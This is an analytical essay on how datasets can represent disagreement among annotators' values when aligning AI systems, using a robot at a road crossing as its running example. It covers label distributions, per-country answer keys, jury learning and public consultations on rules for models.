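Schaekermann and colleagues published their workers' original labels, revised labels, highlighted evidence and full discussions, so anyone can check who changed their mind and what persuaded them. Few value-laden datasets include nearly this much detail. Homayounirad and colleagues knew of only one collection of arguments that included several people's value labels for each item.

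For each item, a dataset that allows users to judge its labels would include:

- every annotator's first label, given before any discussion or review, with an anonymous code that stays the same across items
- the picture, context and version of the instructions that each annotator had at the time
- each annotator's own account of a disagreement, with "the picture is unclear", "the instructions are unclear" and "this is a matter of opinion" among the choices
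- any later labels, along with what had changed in between
- judgements that the project rejected, and the reason
- who made the final decision, and by what rule

It would also help to have annotators label a small sample twice, some weeks apart. The more often they contradict their own earlier labels, the more of their disagreements with each other are probably due to slips or uncertainty.

These records are easy to keep, because most of the information already exists while the project is running. Publishing them takes more care, since a unique combination of age, disability and nationality could identify someone even without a name. A project can reduce that risk by releasing personal details only in broad categories or only to approved researchers.

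The invented records below show what the extra information would reveal about two pictures of road crossings:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 3 "help", 2 "wait" | 3 "help", 2 "wait" |
| Reason the annotators gave | They couldn't see the traffic light | They disagreed about unrequested offers |
| What the project did | Supplied a wider photograph, which showed that the light was broken | Asked an adjudicator to decide |
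| Annotators' labels afterwards | 5 "help" | 3 "help", 2 "wait" |
| Label in the answer key | "help" | "help" |

An ordinary answer key would contain only the last row, so the two pictures would look equally settled. The full record shows that the wider photograph changed both dissenters' minds about picture 1, while the two people who chose "wait" for picture 2 still prefer that answer.

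## How can a dataset represent people who hold different standards?

Five annotators may see the same photograph of a road crossing and understand the same instructions, yet three choose "help" and two choose "wait". The split is easy to record, but a developer also has to decide what a model should learn from it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on this problem and distinguishes three aims. A model could present the range of views people hold, follow one view when told to, or give each answer as often as some population does. Wu and Bodhwani add that developers also have to say whose judgements define success, whichever aim they choose.

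### Publishing how people split

The most direct approach is to publish the distribution of labels and compare the model's probabilities with it. Imagine that 100 people label the crossing, and 60 choose to offer help aloud, 35 to wait unless asked and 5 to take the person's arm. One way to score a model is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of people who chose action *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives it. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means that the model and the people have no answers in common. These are three invented models:

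| Model | Offer aloud | Wait | Take the arm | Matches the top answer? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1% | 1% | Yes | 0.38 |
| B | 55% | 40% | 5% | Yes | 0.05 |
| C | 45% | 50% | 5% | No | 0.15 |

An ordinary answer key would give A and B full marks and C none. But C scores better than A against the distribution of people's answers, because A puts almost all its probability on one answer to a question that divides people.

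A model can also be trained on everyone's answers instead of a single answer key. With a single key, the model minimizes its loss by giving the keyed answer a probability of 100%. With everyone's answers, the average loss is −Σ *P*(*y*) log *Q*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of people who gave answer *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the model's probability for it. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people.

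The best-known datasets of this kind contain text. One of them, GlobalOpinionQA, pairs survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, used it to compare a method that trains on published distributions with their own, which doesn't. Their method has a language model generate several viewpoints for each demographic group in a country, predict an answer from each viewpoint and average the results. They measured how closely the predictions matched the real distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, where 0 is again perfect. The results show that publishing a distribution doesn't ensure that a model will learn it. Training on real distributions gave the better match for one of four models (0.217 against 0.292) but a far worse one for another (0.539), while their own method stayed below 0.30 for all four.

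Wu and colleagues also tried three ways of combining the imagined groups: weighting them by population share, weighting them equally, and giving smaller groups more weight. Equal weights matched the surveys best overall, slightly ahead of population shares. This is odd, since the surveys are meant to reflect the whole population. Equal weights seem to have done better because the model's predictions were worse for larger groups, so reducing those groups' influence reduced the error. The result doesn't show whether equal weights are fairer.

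A small distance can also hide serious mistakes. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a distance of only 0.1, even though it omits the view of one person in ten. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups correctly predicts an even split overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

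Small samples can also misrepresent people's views. If a population is split 60–40 between two answers, a model that predicted this split exactly would still be off by 17 percentage points on average when scored against the answers of five random people. With a hundred people, the error would be about 4 points. A sample of five has a 59% chance of missing a view held by one person in ten.

Even a perfect match is a poor basis for choosing actions. A robot that chose actions at random in proportion to the labels in the table would grab one pedestrian in twenty. It would do what a randomly chosen annotator wanted only 48.5% of the time, compared with 60% if it always offered help aloud. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how to act on those beliefs.

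### Giving each country its own answer

A dataset can instead keep one correct answer per item but state whose answer it is. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 countries, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the United States. It turns answer options from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs, into pictures. One question asks whether people have a duty towards society to have children. For each question, an image model drew a neutral scene and edited it into two versions, such as one for "agree" and one for "disagree", with the same people and setting in both. After human review, 224 of 290 questions remained, each with two pairs of pictures.

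The model receives a country's name, a question and two pictures, and must choose the picture that better fits the country's typical values. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore clothing, architecture and other regional cues. Six models averaged 72.8% accuracy when the options were in words and 62.6% when they were in pictures. Guessing would give 50%.

The models matched the pictures to the right options 86.5% of the time. Even on questions where a model had done this, the average was 64.9% with pictures and 72.6% with words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble applying their knowledge of a country to images.

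Part of the gap may have another explanation. The survey's respondents chose between verbal options, and nobody asked people in the 13 countries to choose between the pictures. A drawing of a family may suggest things that the word "agree" doesn't, such as wealth or happiness, and people might respond to those as well. Testing this would require showing the pictures to a sample of people in each country. The reviewers were members of the research team, and the four who scored a sample of pairs to check the automatic judge came from China and Germany.

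ValueGround's labels are better documented than VIVA's. They come from a public survey of a named population, so someone who dislikes a label can look up the answers behind it. But the dataset largely replaces a worldwide default with a default for each country, since it still assigns the same correct answer to everyone in Mexico.

The method for choosing that answer is also cruder than a majority vote. Wang and colleagues average a country's responses on the survey's original scale and assign the label at the nearer end. In the crowded-train study by Niiya and colleagues, the average willingness to offer a seat to the woman who was 10% likely to be pregnant was 3.01 in the United States and 2.49 in Japan. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so ValueGround's rule would make "offer" correct for the United States, by a hundredth of a point, and "don't offer" correct for Japan.

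An average can even fall on the opposite side of the scale from the majority. If 60% of people answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 10 and 40% answer 10, the average is 7, so the label is the upper end although most people answered in the lower half. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are coarse tendencies and leave out the diversity of views within a country. They chose two endpoints because finer distinctions are hard to draw. Such simplification is common. According to Wu and Bodhwani, an earlier review of 105 benchmarks for cultural alignment found that 97.1% focused on majorities.

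The models also scored higher for the United States (68.8%) than for Mexico (58.1%), and their scores for Turkey and India were similar to Mexico's. A developer who used one of these models instead of a survey to fill in national norms would probably introduce more errors for those three countries than for the United States.

For the crossing, nationality may not be the most useful way to divide people. Blind people in Tokyo and Chicago could have more in common with each other on this question than with sighted people in their own cities.

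### Keeping several actions open

*ROBOT VALUES*, a dataset of household scenes, lists 59,612 actions, about seven per image. Han and colleagues included this range so that they would not have to decide whose values should come first. Someone who puts privacy first and someone who puts safety first can both find an action that suits them.

The people whose values these actions serve are fictional, however. The researchers took details such as age, country and occupation from World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries and had language models invent a household scene for each profile. The models then proposed 17 actions, wrote first-person reactions for the people affected and used those reactions to name the value behind each action. Automatic checks removed many scenes and actions, and one author spent about 30 hours looking through the remaining images. The dataset offers a variety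 of views, but because no survey respondent gave an opinion about a robot, it can't show how many people hold any of them, or whether a real person in such a household would recognise the value attributed to them.

The researchers measured the models' leaning towards safety and away from privacy by counting each choice as a win for the chosen action's value over the values of the rejected actions. They then told the ten models which value to put first. Accuracy was between 65% and 80% when the model's usual choice already served the requested value, but fell to between 13.4% and 24.6% when the two conflicted, about the same as picking an action at random (20%).

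A model that ignored the instructions and always repeated its usual choice would score zero in the conflicting cases, so the instructions seem to have moved the models off their defaults some of the time, though often to the wrong action. Part of the problem was that the models didn't always recognise which value an action served, but even when they did, their accuracy in conflicting cases was at most 29.3%. Most of the models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, so larger ones may follow such instructions better.

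After Han and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on part of the *ROBOT VALUES* dataset, its accuracy on new conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. Its accuracy on a separate text dataset about values rose only from 48% to 53.5%, which suggests that it had mainly learned how *ROBOT VALUES* pairs values with actions. If a family understands "privacy" differently from how the model-written labels apply it, the trained robot would follow the labels.

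The measured preferences may also depend on how the dataset presents the choice. A conference abstract for the same project, *RobotValues*, describes two actions per image instead of about seven. It highlights compliance and conformity as values the models ranked low, whereas the longer paper emphasises privacy. On overriding defaults, the abstract reports only that the models sometimes failed to do so.

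Leaving the answer open also means that a model's own choice can't be wrong. That seems reasonable when a robot encounters a spill and a crying woman in a hallway. But a developer who wants to know whether a robot should ever film someone in tears can't find out from a list that counts every action that passed the checks as plausible. If the user names no value, the robot will follow a default that nobody in the household chose.

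### Choosing the jury

Another approach is to keep everyone's labels and let the developer decide, openly, whose will count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for classifying toxic comments. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's earlier labels and personal characteristics. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people, half of them women and a third of them Black. The system picks annotators from the dataset who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. It repeats this with many different juries so that the result doesn't depend on one selection of annotators.

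When asked to compose juries, content moderators chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the changed decisions were better.

At the crossing, a developer could use the invented poll in which 71.4% of sighted people in group A and 30% of blind people favoured offering help. On a jury of eight people from group A and four blind people, about seven would be expected to vote for the offer. With the numbers reversed, about five would. The developer has to choose between these juries on moral grounds, just as they would have to choose a weight for blind people's votes. But an outsider can understand and dispute "eight of the twelve jurors are blind" much more easily than a weight in a formula.

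A jury can only draw on people who labelled part of the dataset, so a developer can't include blind jurors if none of the annotators were blind. Wu and Bodhwani likewise argue that when a system combines several perspectives, reweighting them can't restore one that was never included.

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) make a related objection that models of individual annotators work poorly for people who weren't in the training data. Parappan and Henao group labels instead of people, for example by clustering the reasons that annotators wrote. One cluster is about care and solidarity, and another about protection and obeying the law. Their model learns an adjustment for each cluster, and training penalises it when its average prediction for a cluster differs from the cluster's real labels. They tested this on several text datasets and on safety judgements about generated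 images, and report more reliable probabilities across the groups.

This fits the evidence that demographic categories reveal little about what a particular person thinks. But when the groups come from written reasons, the model needs a person's reason before it can predict that person's label. This is easier than predicting what someone will say about a new picture, because an annotator who writes that strangers should leave blind people alone has already revealed their answer.

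Jury learning also raises a question of consent. Each juror is a prediction based on a real person's past labels, and these predictions can be used as votes for years on items the person never saw. Someone who agreed to label 50 comments may not have agreed to that, and may have changed their mind since.

### Asking the public for rules

Labels express people's standards one item at a time. A developer can also ask people about the rules themselves and use those rules in training or in instructions to annotators.

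In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the exercise. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The online platform, Polis, grouped participants by how they voted, and the team looked for statements that had support across the groups.

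The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's existing principles by about half, and put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each list. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research.

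Requiring support across groups excludes the questions that divide them. Participants disagreed, for instance, over whether an AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the list included no rule on it. The remaining rules have a strong claim to acceptance, but developers get no guidance on the questions where they need it most. Wu and Bodhwani classify such exercises as an alternative to representing the distribution of opinion, because broad agreement on a set of rules doesn't preserve the disagreements among participants.

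*Collective alignment* reports on a more international exercise in 2025, in which OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants judged possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their preferences. According to OpenAI, they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed parts of it in response to disagreements.

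OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the disagreements and decided which of them would change the text, so the exercise was closer to a consultation on a developer's rule than to a public decision. One can defend this, since OpenAI is responsible for its models and a majority of 1,000 people could favour something harmful. "Largely agreed" is hard to interpret, because people may agree with most answers to most requests and still object strongly to a few.

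Prepared answers, like model-written drafts, can leave something out, and recruiting a more diverse group of participants doesn't solve this. A thousand people from around the world could compare "take the person's arm" with "walk on", and their choices would not show that most of them would rather ask whether the person wants help.

Samples of this size also include too few of the people most affected. If 1% of adults are blind, a representative sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. Even if blind people in general were evenly divided between "offer" and "wait", ten drawn at random would favour "wait" by seven to three or more about 17% of the time. To find out what blind people think, a project has to recruit more of them than a representative sample would include.

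### What plural image data would need

All these designs are more developed for text than for images. Wu and Bodhwani call multimodal pluralism "underdeveloped", and 22 of the 23 datasets in their inventory contain only text. The exception pairs photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people, with the captions that people from different cultures preferred. However, the inventory omits DIVE, which has repeated ratings of images by people from known groups and comes close to what Wu and Bodhwani ask for. One person coded all the papers, so the inventory may be missing other work too.

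The people in a picture, the people who took it and the people who judge it can all be different, a complication that text mostly lacks. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a dataset may have culturally diverse pictures and very similar raters, or the reverse. If six people in one office labelled a thousand photographs of street crossings from 60 countries, the labels would represent only those six people's standards.

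The survey recommends presenting the same scene in words and in pictures and collecting human judgements of both. For the road crossing, this could show whether people favour helping more when they see a white cane than when they read that a blind person is waiting. Without this comparison, researchers would find it hard to tell whether a model that answers differently in the two formats has made a mistake or responded as people do.

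Collecting judgements costs far more than generating pictures. Wang and colleagues spent about 22 cents to generate each candidate pair of pictures with their full method, so two pairs for each of their 290 questions would cost around $130. Collecting a hundred judgements for each of VIVA's 1,240 pictures would cost about $25,000, assuming a minute per judgement and the $12 an hour that VIVA+ paid. Repeating this in 13 countries would cost over $320,000, not including recruitment and translation. Most university groups probably couldn't afford this, though a large AI company easily could.

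Keeping more detail also reduces privacy. Wu and Bodhwani recommend keeping each person's answers where privacy and licensing permit, but a record of someone's answers to hundreds of moral questions reveals much more about them than their age and nationality do. Combining small groups protects people better but hides the differences that the project was meant to find.

### When the system has to act

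A chatbot can just describe several views, but a robot at the crossing has to speak, wait or do something else, and even waiting is disputed. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for turning disagreement into an action, however carefully the dataset preserves that disagreement.

Apart from counting votes, a developer could choose the action that is least unpopular in the group that likes it least. This sounds like a way to protect minorities. In the invented poll of a hundred annotators, however, it gives a surprising result:

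| Action | Group A | Group B | Blind annotators | Lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help | 71.4% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Wait unless asked | 28.6% | 60% | 70% | 28.6% |

The rule selects "offer help" by 1.4 percentage points, although most of the blind annotators and most of group B prefer "wait". This is because the rule gives group A's objection to waiting the same weight as the blind annotators' objection to being approached. But the robot would rarely approach the sighted people in group A. To account for that, the developer needs to know how much each outcome matters to each group, which a distribution of labels doesn't show.

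The person affected can sometimes choose the standard. A blind person who uses an app that describes streets could set it to speak only when asked, and another user could choose constant advice. Both would get what they want if the model followed the setting more reliably than the models tested on *ROBOT VALUES* followed their instructions. A delivery robot has no such setting for a stranger it meets on the pavement, so it still needs a default.
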